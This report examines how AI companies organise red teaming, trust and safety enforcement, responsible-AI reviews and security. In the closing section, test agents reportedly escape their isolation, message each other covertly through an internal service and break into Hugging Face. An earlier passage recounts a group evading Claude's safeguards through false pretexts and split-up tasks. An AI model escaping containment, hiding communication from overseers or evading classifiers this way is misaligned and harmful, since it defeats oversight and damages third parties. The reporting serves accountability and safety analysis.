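Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) made the charge of "security theater" in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors, but object to presenting it as a remedy for every risk when people don't agree on what the term means. Three of the five authors also contributed to the 2025 paper that proposes giving AI red teams the rules of computer security, so they evidently think the practice is worth repairing. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming performative unless someone tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks the fixes.

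Microsoft's published record gives some evidence that its red team's findings lead to fixes. Bullwinkel and colleagues present five case studies, but only the one on the video service reports a repair, and that flaw was in ordinary software. In the Phi-3 work, findings also changed how Microsoft trained its models. Microsoft may have made other repairs without publishing them, but outsiders have only the red team's own account.

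The best example of a red team affecting a release comes from Anthropic. In February 2025, members of its Frontier Red Team were at a conference when they learned from a controlled trial that the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours in a hotel room going over the results and still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by ten days, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet retelling a *Time* investigation.

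A company that wanted a red team only for appearances would have had little reason to accept that delay, so the trial shows that the team had influence. It does not show that open-ended searching produced the finding, because the trial measured a danger that Anthropic already had in mind. In the strict sense it was an evaluation, though the people who carried it out were called a red team.

According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic recommended in June 2024 that companies adopt clear policies linking the release of new models to red-team results. Such policies would make it harder to ignore a bad finding. Outsiders would still need to know what the team found and what the company changed. But companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some of this, because a detailed account of an unfixed weakness would also help attackers.

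## What do trust and safety teams do once a model is in use?

Trust and safety staff write rules for users, search millions of conversations for violations and decide what happens to the accounts involved. Unlike red teamers, who imitate people who abuse a model, they deal with the people who actually do it. Increasingly, they also deal with users who have broken no rule but may be in danger.

### From internet platforms to chatbots

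Before generative AI, social networks, marketplaces and email services already hired trust and safety staff to remove illegal posts, stop fraud and answer legal requests. These staff mostly reacted to complaints, but Kelley and colleagues describe a field that now tries to build safety into products from the start. They held six-hour workshops with a total of 43 experts on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. The experts came from companies, universities and civil society on three continents, so the study describes the whole field better than the teams at AI developers.

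People tend to copy harmful content, which helped platforms detect it. A platform computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of a known illegal image and looks for uploads that match. This worked well against child abuse imagery because the same several hundred thousand images kept circulating. A generative model can produce a new image every time, which won't match the hash of any known image.

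Anyone who sees a threatening post on a social network can report it, but often the only person who sees a private chatbot conversation is the one planning the harm. Developers do take reports from users, but they don't always reply. In September 2025, researchers used an account registered to a 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* says the company had replied to only one of them after two weeks. OpenAI may have read the other reports, but users who get no reply have little reason to send more.

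The biggest change from trust and safety work at a platform is that the company's own product writes the text. A developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, which a platform cannot do with its users, but the developer also gets more of the blame when the model produces something harmful. A model acting as an agent may break into a computer or send a fraudulent email during a conversation, and deleting the conversation afterwards will not undo that.

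### From a rule to a ban

Trust and safety work starts with a usage policy, which sets rules for customers. Separate documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, cover how the model itself should behave. OpenAI's usage policy prohibits threats, harassment, weapons development and attempts to get around its safeguards, among other things.

Somebody then has to turn each rule into a classifier. The traditional way is to label thousands of examples and train a small model on them. A newer way is to give a reasoning model the written rule and have it judge each text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers written rules of this kind for the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard. Staff can change this kind of classifier by editing the rule, but running a reasoning model on every message costs much more than running a small classifier.

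According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when these systems flag a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it alongside the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour, because a message that looks harmless alone may be part of a harmful pattern. The reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the same person's other accounts, and tries to stop them opening new ones. Banned users can appeal.

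Penalties can be less severe than a permanent ban. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) describes warnings, temporary suspension and permanent removal for people who seek child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Some abuse becomes visible only when an investigator connects several accounts. An advertisement for a dating service, for example, breaks no rule by itself. But one group of accounts used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, according to The News International's *‘From dating scams to fake lawyers’*, which summarises a misuse report that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI thought the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month.

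Staff then use what they have learned to revise the rules. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looked harmless. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that the company is also limiting detail about past mass attacks for users of all ages. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Rules this broad are easier to enforce because nobody has to guess the user's intentions, but they deny answers to people with a good reason to ask.

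### Why most alarms can be false

Serious abuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that users have 10 million conversations a day and that one in 10,000, or 1,000 in all, involves serious abuse. The classifier catches 95% of the abusive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (These numbers are invented.)

real cases flagged = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

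false alarms = 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990

share of alarms that are real = 950 ÷ (950 + 99,990) ≈ 0.9%

Reviewers would have to read about 106 conversations to find one real case. At three minutes each, reviewing the day's alarms would take more than 600 people working eight-hour shifts.

A classifier that caught every abusive conversation would hardly help, because it would add only 50 real cases to the 100,000 conversations already flagged. Halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double the share of alarms that are real. The developer could also have a slower, more accurate model check everything the first one flags. If the second model keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers get 855 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, which is manageable. However, the two models together miss 145 abusive conversations a day, compared with 50 for the first alone. The calculation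 also holds only if the models make different mistakes, and both might flag a realistic murder scene in a novel.

The penalties are graded because of this arithmetic. If a classifier wrongly interrupts an answer, the user is annoyed and rephrases the question. A wrongful ban can make people lose their work, and a wrongful call to the police can do far more harm, so a person should review the evidence before either step.

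### An espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. The company called the group GTG-1002 and attributed the operation to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how its Threat Intelligence team responded.

The group had got past Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. It had also divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked routine, so a classifier that judged one request at a time would have had little reason to flag them. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually exposed the operation.

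During the ten-day investigation, the team banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, and the team confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect such attacks earlier.

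The team stopped the operation, but only after the first break-ins. Almost everything outsiders know about the case comes from Anthropic, which did not publish the evidence for its attribution. The company also sees only what happens on Claude, so it cannot tell what the group did with other tools or whether the group moved to another developer's model.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people mostly approving the important steps. This division of work affects what investigators should look for. In a later analysis of 832 accounts banned under its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that dangerous users now stood out by how well they organised the AI's work rather than by their technical skill.

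### When to tell the police

Detecting misuse achieves little if nobody acts on it. In February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. The province sued OpenAI in September, claiming that the company had not alerted the police after detecting violent exchanges in which the attacker planned the killings with ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly apologised for the failure to alert the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. If the province is right, the detection systems worked, and the failure was the decision not to report what they found.

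As of April 2026, OpenAI's stated policy is to notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The user does not have to have named a target, a weapon and a time for this to apply, because people planning violence may not tell a chatbot everything. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

A lower bar for referrals would probably catch more real plans, but it would also send officers to the homes of people who were angry or writing fiction. Some users might then stop talking about violent thoughts, including some whom a conversation could have calmed. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure. Without knowing how many cases reviewers considered or how many referrals were justified, outsiders cannot judge whether over 200 referrals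 in three months is too many or too few. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and updates every six months.

### Children and users in distress

AI developers adopted some child-protection practices from internet platforms almost unchanged. OpenAI compares uploads with hashes of known abuse images and uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to look for new ones. Its Child Safety Team reports what it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a new detection tool, guidance for developers and support for police investigators in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

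The clearing house could become a bottleneck. Kelley and colleagues recall that in 2023 one viral meme caused NCMEC's first day with a million reports. Staff coped because software could group the near-identical reports. A million different AI-generated images would be much harder to group.

Work on users' mental health has less precedent in fraud prevention. A user who talks about suicide has done nothing wrong, and a ban might cut off someone who needs help, so staff need other measures, such as showing local crisis services or alerting a parent. OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's cannot read the chats, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In August 2026 the company added ChatGPT for Teens, which should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence, according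 to *OpenAI boosts mental health safeguards for teens* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, tested the safeguards with more than 4,000 prompts before and after that launch. Its testers also opened over a dozen accounts posing as teenagers and talked to ChatGPT about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide, sometimes for an hour. The linked parents' accounts received only a handful of alerts, and ChatGPT did not refer the user to professional help in many conversations that called for it. Clinical reviewers found much of the crisis advice sound, and ChatGPT refused sexual role play.

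OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active (*Los Angeles Times' ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). That could explain the missing alerts, but it seems unlikely to explain the missing referrals, which ChatGPT should have made in the conversation itself. California will require both crisis referrals and parental alerts when Adam's Law takes effect in July 2027. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Common Sense Media sponsored the law and OpenAI endorsed it.

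On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. They accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and of misleading users about the risks, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) traces the legal approach to New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta.

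OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the allegations may date from before the teen version launched in August, though the states doubt it is any safer. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has found the claims to be true.

Whatever the courts decide, the lawsuits concern a problem that enforcement staff cannot solve alone. Staff can ban a scammer, but if the model flatters a lonely teenager or agrees with a user's delusion, the people who train it have to change its behaviour. Trust and safety staff can give the trainers examples of these failures.

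### Who does the work

Anthropic's trust and safety organisation, Safeguards, writes and runs the detection systems and enforces the usage policy. It includes the Threat Intelligence team. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team's leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The team's work has expanded well beyond hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also covers influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

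OpenAI has a Child Safety Team, investigators who publish reports on scams and influence operations, and a Safety Systems group whose work extends to training models and interpretability. Google had a company-wide trust and safety organisation before it had Gemini. Google DeepMind's researchers also contribute probes to Gemini's defences. A company-wide team can draw on long experience with spam and fraud, but it has to divide its attention between Gemini and older products.

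These names cover different amounts of work. The Safeguards team's work at Anthropic includes building classifiers, which a traditional platform might leave to its engineering department. Developers also have to enforce their rules when customers use a model through another company's cloud service, where they may see less of what happens.

The staff are more varied than in most other safety functions, and include policy writers, fraud and intelligence investigators, content reviewers, engineers and child-protection specialists. Kelley and colleagues recruited people with backgrounds in law enforcement, journalism, human rights, mediation and education, as well as machine learning. This variety is useful because the harms differ so much that an investigator who traces the money in a scam may not be the right person to judge whether a teenager is suicidal.

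Reviewing also takes an emotional toll, which has long worried people in the field. The experts in the workshops hoped that AI could spare moderators some of the worst material and help them investigate at scale. They predicted that attackers would benefit from generative AI first and defenders would catch up later.

### What the published figures measure

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), compared with 690,000 in the same months of 2025. The increase doesn't show that abuse grew, because Claude may have had more users, detection may have improved, or somebody may have opened accounts in bulk. The two figures may also count different things, since the older page mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, while the newer one also mentions breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported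 countries.

Anthropic (2025) also reports receiving 35,000 appeals and reversing about 1,000 bans, or roughly 3% of those appealed. This doesn't show what share of all bans were correct, because most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have been innocent people who switched to another chatbot.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026. The total includes follow-up reports, and OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image, so it is not a count of offenders. The page also lists 620 government requests for account data other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies.

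A better measure of success would be how much abuse remains after enforcement. Staff can estimate this by having people label a random sample of conversations, but that takes a lot of labeling when abuse is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were abusive, for example, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one abusive case, and reviewers would read thousands of innocent people's chats to find it. OpenAI has developed a method called LASER that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. A sample chosen this way is good for finding failures, but it overstates how common they are unless staff correct for how they chose it.

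Trust and safety teams also need to work quickly, especially when an agent does the damage. Anthropic said it investigated GTG-1002 for ten days after detecting the group, but it did not say how long the group had already been using Claude.

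## What do responsible-AI, ethics and policy groups do?

Responsible-AI staff try to catch problems while engineers are still deciding what to build, whereas trust and safety staff mostly act after somebody has misused a product. Responsible-AI staff also worry as much about harm from products that work as intended as about misuse. For example, software that ranks job applicants can treat some of them unfairly even when nobody misuses it.

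Responsible AI developed as a field before chatbots. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs, including one from Microsoft, that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Good average scores had hidden this gap. Around the same time, large technology companies began publishing ethical principles for AI and hiring people to apply them.

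### From a principle to a product requirement

Microsoft has six principles for responsible AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. An engineer can't build "fairness" without knowing what to measure, so the company also has an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft (2022) published the second version in June of that year. The company has since redesigned it, but the 2022 text still shows in unusual detail how such a programme works.

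A product team starts with an impact assessment, usually while defining the product's purpose. In Microsoft's template, the team lists everyone affected by each intended use, with the possible benefits and harms for each. It also explains how the system would solve the intended problem. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team updates the assessment at least once a year, and when it adds a use or moves to a new release stage.

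For fairness, the team picks the demographic groups most at risk of worse service and sets its own targets:

each group's performance ≥ chosen minimum

best group's performance − worst group's performance ≤ chosen maximum gap

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a speech recogniser must get at least 90% of words right for every group, with a gap of at most 5 percentage points between groups. If it scores 97% for one accent and 91% for another, it meets the minimum but exceeds the allowed gap by one point. The team must then reconsider the training data and the design, although Microsoft admits that it is seldom clear how to trade one group's performance against another's.

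A missed target doesn't necessarily stop the launch. The team can document a justifiable cause, such as background noise, and tell customers which groups may get worse results. Under several other goals, a team that misses its release criteria agrees with its reviewers on a plan to manage the gap until it can close it. These rules make a shortfall hard to overlook, but they rely heavily on reviewers to judge how large a shortfall is tolerable.

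### Sensitive uses

Most products follow the ordinary process, but the Office of Responsible AI, Microsoft's central team for this work, looks more closely at those that could do serious harm. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or undermine human rights. Software that decides who gets healthcare first qualifies under the first criterion, and cameras that could discourage people from assembling in public qualify under the last.

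Microsoft separately keeps a list of restricted uses, which the Office defines and updates. Product teams also consider foreseeable uses that nobody designed or tested the system for, which Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* calls unsupported uses. In 2022 the company decided to examine every system that claims to infer people's emotions, because it wanted scientific grounds for such claims (Microsoft (2022)).

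According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the Sensitive Uses team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, more than 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% involved systems built for a particular customer. Customer-specific systems might never appear in a public product catalogue, so an internal review may be the only review they get before use.

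One of the agents was Copilot Cowork, which can send emails and manage calendars. Reviewers worried about jailbreaks, inaccurate work and instructions hidden in outside content. The product team made Cowork ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Cowork also refuses to assess individual employees' performance, a restriction that concerns workplace fairness more than security.

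Staff reviewing Copilot Health identified the risk that an answer that is correct in general could be dangerous for a particular person. For example, someone who asks about calf pain may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight. A list of banned topics would not catch this risk. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and over 250 clinicians from more than two dozen countries helped evaluate it. Microsoft released it to selected American adults in May 2026.

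These cases suggest that reviews change products, but Microsoft chose the cases. The number of launches that reviewers delayed or refused would be better evidence of their power than the number of submissions, which measures their workload.

### Rules that can keep up

In the same twelve months, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release. No central office could study each one closely, so employees answer a few factual questions and software sends them the requirements that apply. The Office also relies on "champions", people inside product groups who help colleagues follow the rules.

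More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the latest version of the Standard. Unlike earlier versions, it also covers the deployment of other companies' AI. It has core requirements for every model, platform and application, and extra ones for particular situations, such as agents or frontier models. When a new risk appears, the Office can add a requirement for that situation without rewriting the whole document.

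Staff also build tools that turn written rules into tests. Microsoft's open-source framework ASSERT generates tests from a developer's plain-language description of how an agent should behave. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes another tool, RAMPART, which turns a red team's findings into tests that engineers can repeat whenever the product changes. These tools save work, but the quality of a test depends on the description it is based on. Microsoft researchers have also found serious validity problems in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of one model to judge another.

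### What happened to the ethics teams

Microsoft also had a smaller Ethics and Society team, which helped designers apply the principles to particular products. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the company had laid off the whole team but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote and administered the rules.

Meta, by contrast, broke up its Responsible AI team that November. Most of the staff moved to the generative AI group, according to Reuters, citing The Information, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta told reporters that it wanted these people closer to product development and that they would keep working on responsible AI across the company (Computing's *Meta disbands responsible AI team*). That is a reasonable argument, since a distant ethics team often hears about a product too late, but staff who report to the head of a product have less freedom to object to it. The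 team was already weaker because some of its members had lost their jobs earlier in the year (TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*).

Meta now has a company-wide Risk Review, which grew out of its privacy reviews rather than the old team. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, says in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI fills in forms, finds the relevant legal requirements and scans proposals for problems. Protti wants manual work to be the fallback, with experts concentrating on new and high-impact cases. This should work well for familiar problems, such as a missing privacy control, but the software could classify an unfamiliar harm as routine, so that no expert sees it.

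Google had a Responsible Innovation team that checked new products against its AI principles. In early 2024 it split up the team and moved much of the work to trust and safety. In February 2025 it dropped from the principles its pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google still employs researchers who study social harm, including several who ran the trust and safety workshops.

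OpenAI divides responsible-AI questions among its model policy team, the people who write rules for users, and its child-safety and mental-health specialists. It never had a product range like Microsoft's or Google's for a central office to review. Dividing the questions this way gives each one a group to answer it, but a harm that no group clearly covers could go unnoticed.

### What ethics staff told researchers

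Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Much of the work they heard about was reactive, with companies acting after bad publicity. People also often did ethics work on top of their official jobs. The practitioners wanted their employers to anticipate harm and to reward the people who prevented it.

Two years later, Ali, Christin and colleagues described similar frustrations in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Ethics staff had trouble getting attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers wanted numbers, which ethics staff often could not supply. Ethics staff had little formal authority and relied on colleagues' goodwill, but frequent reorganisations broke up their working relationships. People who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

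Microsoft's programme addresses some of these problems in principle. A compulsory review doesn't depend on goodwill, release criteria give managers numbers, and champions in many departments make the programme less vulnerable to the loss of one team. The company has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. Only independent interviews with staff could establish whether it has become safer for them to object.

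Later research suggests that formal processes have their own drawback, because they make some ethical objections harder to raise. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics in industry. The interviewees had learned to persuade product teams by presenting ethics as preparation for regulation or as quality control. This worked, but it left little room for objections that had nothing to do with regulation or quality. A reviewer can say that a hiring tool breaks the law or makes too many errors, but will find it harder to argue that nobody should build an accurate, legal one. Meta's decision to run its reviews from the compliance department fits this pattern.

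In the interviews published in 2025, Chinese red teamers also described testing that started too late and managers who disliked the results. The earlier complaints are therefore less likely to be unique to ethics staff or to Western companies. None of these studies used a representative sample, so they are better evidence of how companies sideline such work than of how often they do.

### Three meanings of "policy"

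Responsible-AI staff often work alongside people with "policy" in their job titles, who may do any of three jobs. Some decide how a model should behave, as OpenAI's model policy team does in its work on the Model Spec. Some decide what customers may do with the product, and trust and safety staff enforce those rules. Others work on what governments should do, a field usually called public policy or government affairs.

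Emotional dependence on chatbots involves rules for products, users and companies. Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy is a product rule. It requires product teams to prevent humanlike behaviour that could draw users into an emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. An age limit on a companion app is a rule for users, and Adam's Law in California is a rule for companies. Writing these rules also takes different skills, since an expert on adolescent psychology may write an excellent product rule without knowing how to get a bill through a legislature.

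On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI that shows how companies choose their representatives. Council speaker Julie Menin was promoting a package of bills. One would let people harmed by AI sue developers in certain circumstances, and would require outside validation of some AI systems before deployment in the city. Another would give whistleblowers a share of the fines. The council was also considering a "kill switch" for rogue systems.

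According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, Meta sent Shane Cahill, an AI policy director, and Google sent Alice Friend, an AI policy executive. SpaceX's AI unit sent nobody, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena.

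Menin asked the companies to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Dwyer did not know the figure and said it made no difference whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable." Menin called the reply "flippant at best", as KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports.

The reply was better than that, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate the number and a red teamer could only have offered a personal estimate. Dwyer also gave the council a standard to hold OpenAI to by saying that developers should not train a model without an extremely strong case that they can keep it under control. The next question was whether OpenAI could already make such a case. Only weeks earlier, the company had called full safety cases an aspiration. Policy staff can state the rule, but councillors would need to hear from the people who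 test and monitor the models to find out whether OpenAI follows it.

Anthropic chose Graham, who tests models, to speak to the council. The Frontier Red Team's job includes telling the public what it finds, so Graham was a practised spokesperson as well as a technical witness. His selection therefore doesn't show that Anthropic takes technical evidence more seriously than its rivals do.

### Policy research and lobbying

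A policy researcher tries to find out what a rule would do, while a lobbyist tries to get officials to adopt, change or drop it. For the council's proposed validation requirement, a researcher might estimate how many systems it would cover, what each check would cost and how many failures the checks would catch. A lobbyist might use the same estimate to ask for an exemption. American companies have to disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government but have no similar duty for policy research.

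A company's research can be honest even when the company has an interest in the result. It deserves more trust if the researchers publish their data and methods, chose the question before they knew the answer, and sometimes report findings that are unwelcome to their employer. A paper that appears a week before a vote and supports only the company's position is closer to lobbying than to research, regardless of the author's job title.

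Public policy work also includes compliance and helping to design reporting frameworks. While redesigning its Standard, Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws to work out what its engineers would have to do. It also joined an informal group, led by the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), that developed a new version of a framework for companies to report on their AI practices. Companies' help is useful because they know what information they can realistically supply. Taking part also gives them a say in which questions they will have to answer, without lobbying legislators.

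### Studying what AI does to society

At Anthropic, the Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams study how AI affects people and the economy. They produce papers, datasets and surveys, and rarely decide whether a product can launch.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that resembles classic responsible-AI work. The researchers wrote descriptions of 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, then changed only the age, gender or race of the person concerned and compared Claude 2's answers. Without any correction, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour older people. Instructions such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal greatly reduced these differences. The study gave developers a way to test a model for discrimination, though the researchers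 did not endorse using one for such decisions.

The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025, tracks how people use Claude for work. A model matches each conversation with Claude to a task in a US government database of occupations. Analysts see totals for groups of conversations, not individual chats. In the first results, people in about 36% of occupations appeared to use Claude for at least a quarter of the job's tasks. Claude helped someone do a task in 57% of the conversations and largely did the task itself in 43%.

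Because Anthropic publishes data from the Index, outside economists can check its conclusions or reach their own. The data cover only people who use Claude, and they describe tasks rather than jobs. If an accountant has Claude write a formula, the conversation doesn't show whether the accountant saved an hour, spent it correcting the formula or later lost the job. To find that out, economists need records of employment and pay, which no AI developer has.

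Such research improves safety less directly than a product review does, because somebody outside the research team has to act on it. A government might fund worker retraining because of it, or a developer might learn from it that customers are using a model for decisions it handles badly.

### Are ethics and frontier risk separate fields?

The argument became bitter in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known critique of language models replied that the letter focused on imaginary future dangers and left out the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and reinforcing discrimination. Some people who work on ethics still fear that talk of extinction draws money and political attention away from existing harms.

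Some who work on catastrophic risk also want to keep the fields apart, but for different reasons. A reviewer who is good at finding bias in a hiring tool has no special ability to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen. The evidence also differs, because researchers can measure discrimination in thousands of past decisions but have to assess a catastrophe before one has happened. If one office handled both, frequent complaints about ordinary products might crowd out a rare danger, or the rare danger might always take priority because the stakes are so high.

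People who want the fields closer together point out that both depend on controlling the same models. Developers use training, classifiers and access limits against both hateful images and cyberattacks. Kelley and colleagues' definition of responsible AI already includes jailbreaks, sycophancy and models that misinterpret their goals, which alignment researchers would consider part of their own field. Agents make the boundary harder to draw. When Microsoft's reviewers examined Cowork, they had to consider both hidden instructions that could take over the agent and the fair treatment of employees.

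There are good reasons to keep separate specialists for different harms, but little reason to give them separate processes. Microsoft's current Standard is a sensible compromise. A team building a frontier model meets the company's rules on severe risks through the same system that covers fairness and privacy, while experts in biology or cybersecurity assess the dangers in their fields. Even with a shared system, a company's leaders have to decide how much money and attention each kind of harm should get, which was the main concern of the 2023 letter's critics.

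## Are security, monitoring and assurance teams part of safety?

Agents have also blurred the boundary between safety and security. Security staff traditionally protected the company from people, such as spies who wanted the model's weights, criminals who wanted customer data, and dishonest employees. Safety staff dealt with what the model might say or help somebody do. A model that only answered questions could not break into anything, so the two groups had little reason to share work.

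OpenAI still divided the work roughly this way in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The security chapter covers protecting weights, training data and customer data, with measures such as encryption and requiring several people to approve access. Loss of control over a model appears in a different chapter, among the risks that safety staff assess. The framework lists running models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections under insider threats, next to employee screening. OpenAI also has separate incident plans for AI safety and cybersecurity, and both could apply if an agent breaks into a computer.

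### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, with safeguards reduced, could attack computer systems. Nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. But they got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

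A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the agents could write files to Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software components. They used it to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. On 4 July the service became unstable and went down, and the next day OpenAI began treating this as a security incident.

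OpenAI took another two weeks to discover that its agents had attacked a different company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

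CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates that behaviour to more than two months before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

The old division of labour probably made these signs harder to interpret. A failing server looks like a problem for infrastructure or security staff, while agents that pass each other messages would interest an alignment researcher. Containment depended on the people who designed the test, the people who ran Artifactory and the people who answered alerts, and any of them could reasonably have thought someone else was in charge of it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

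Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that OpenAI employees decided how to test and supervise the model, and how quickly to resume work after the incident. It argues that the nonprofit controlling OpenAI is ultimately accountable, because state attorneys general had secured commitments from it on such decisions. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments, and asked the court to order better safeguards (EconoTimes). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro. Anthropic has had this problem too, in three incidents.

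### Four layers of protection

In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI describes four layers of protection. As 日本時事新聞 summarises them, they are alignment, isolation, blocking safeguards, and monitoring with a response. The layers correspond to kinds of work more neatly than to teams:

- Alignment researchers and the staff who carry out safety training try to make the model behave as intended.
- Security and infrastructure engineers limit the files, tools and networks it can reach.
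- Engineers who build classifiers, often alongside trust and safety staff, block dangerous requests and actions.
- Monitoring needs people from several functions. Alignment researchers know what misbehaviour looks like in a model's reasoning, security staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm, and trust and safety investigators look into customers after release.

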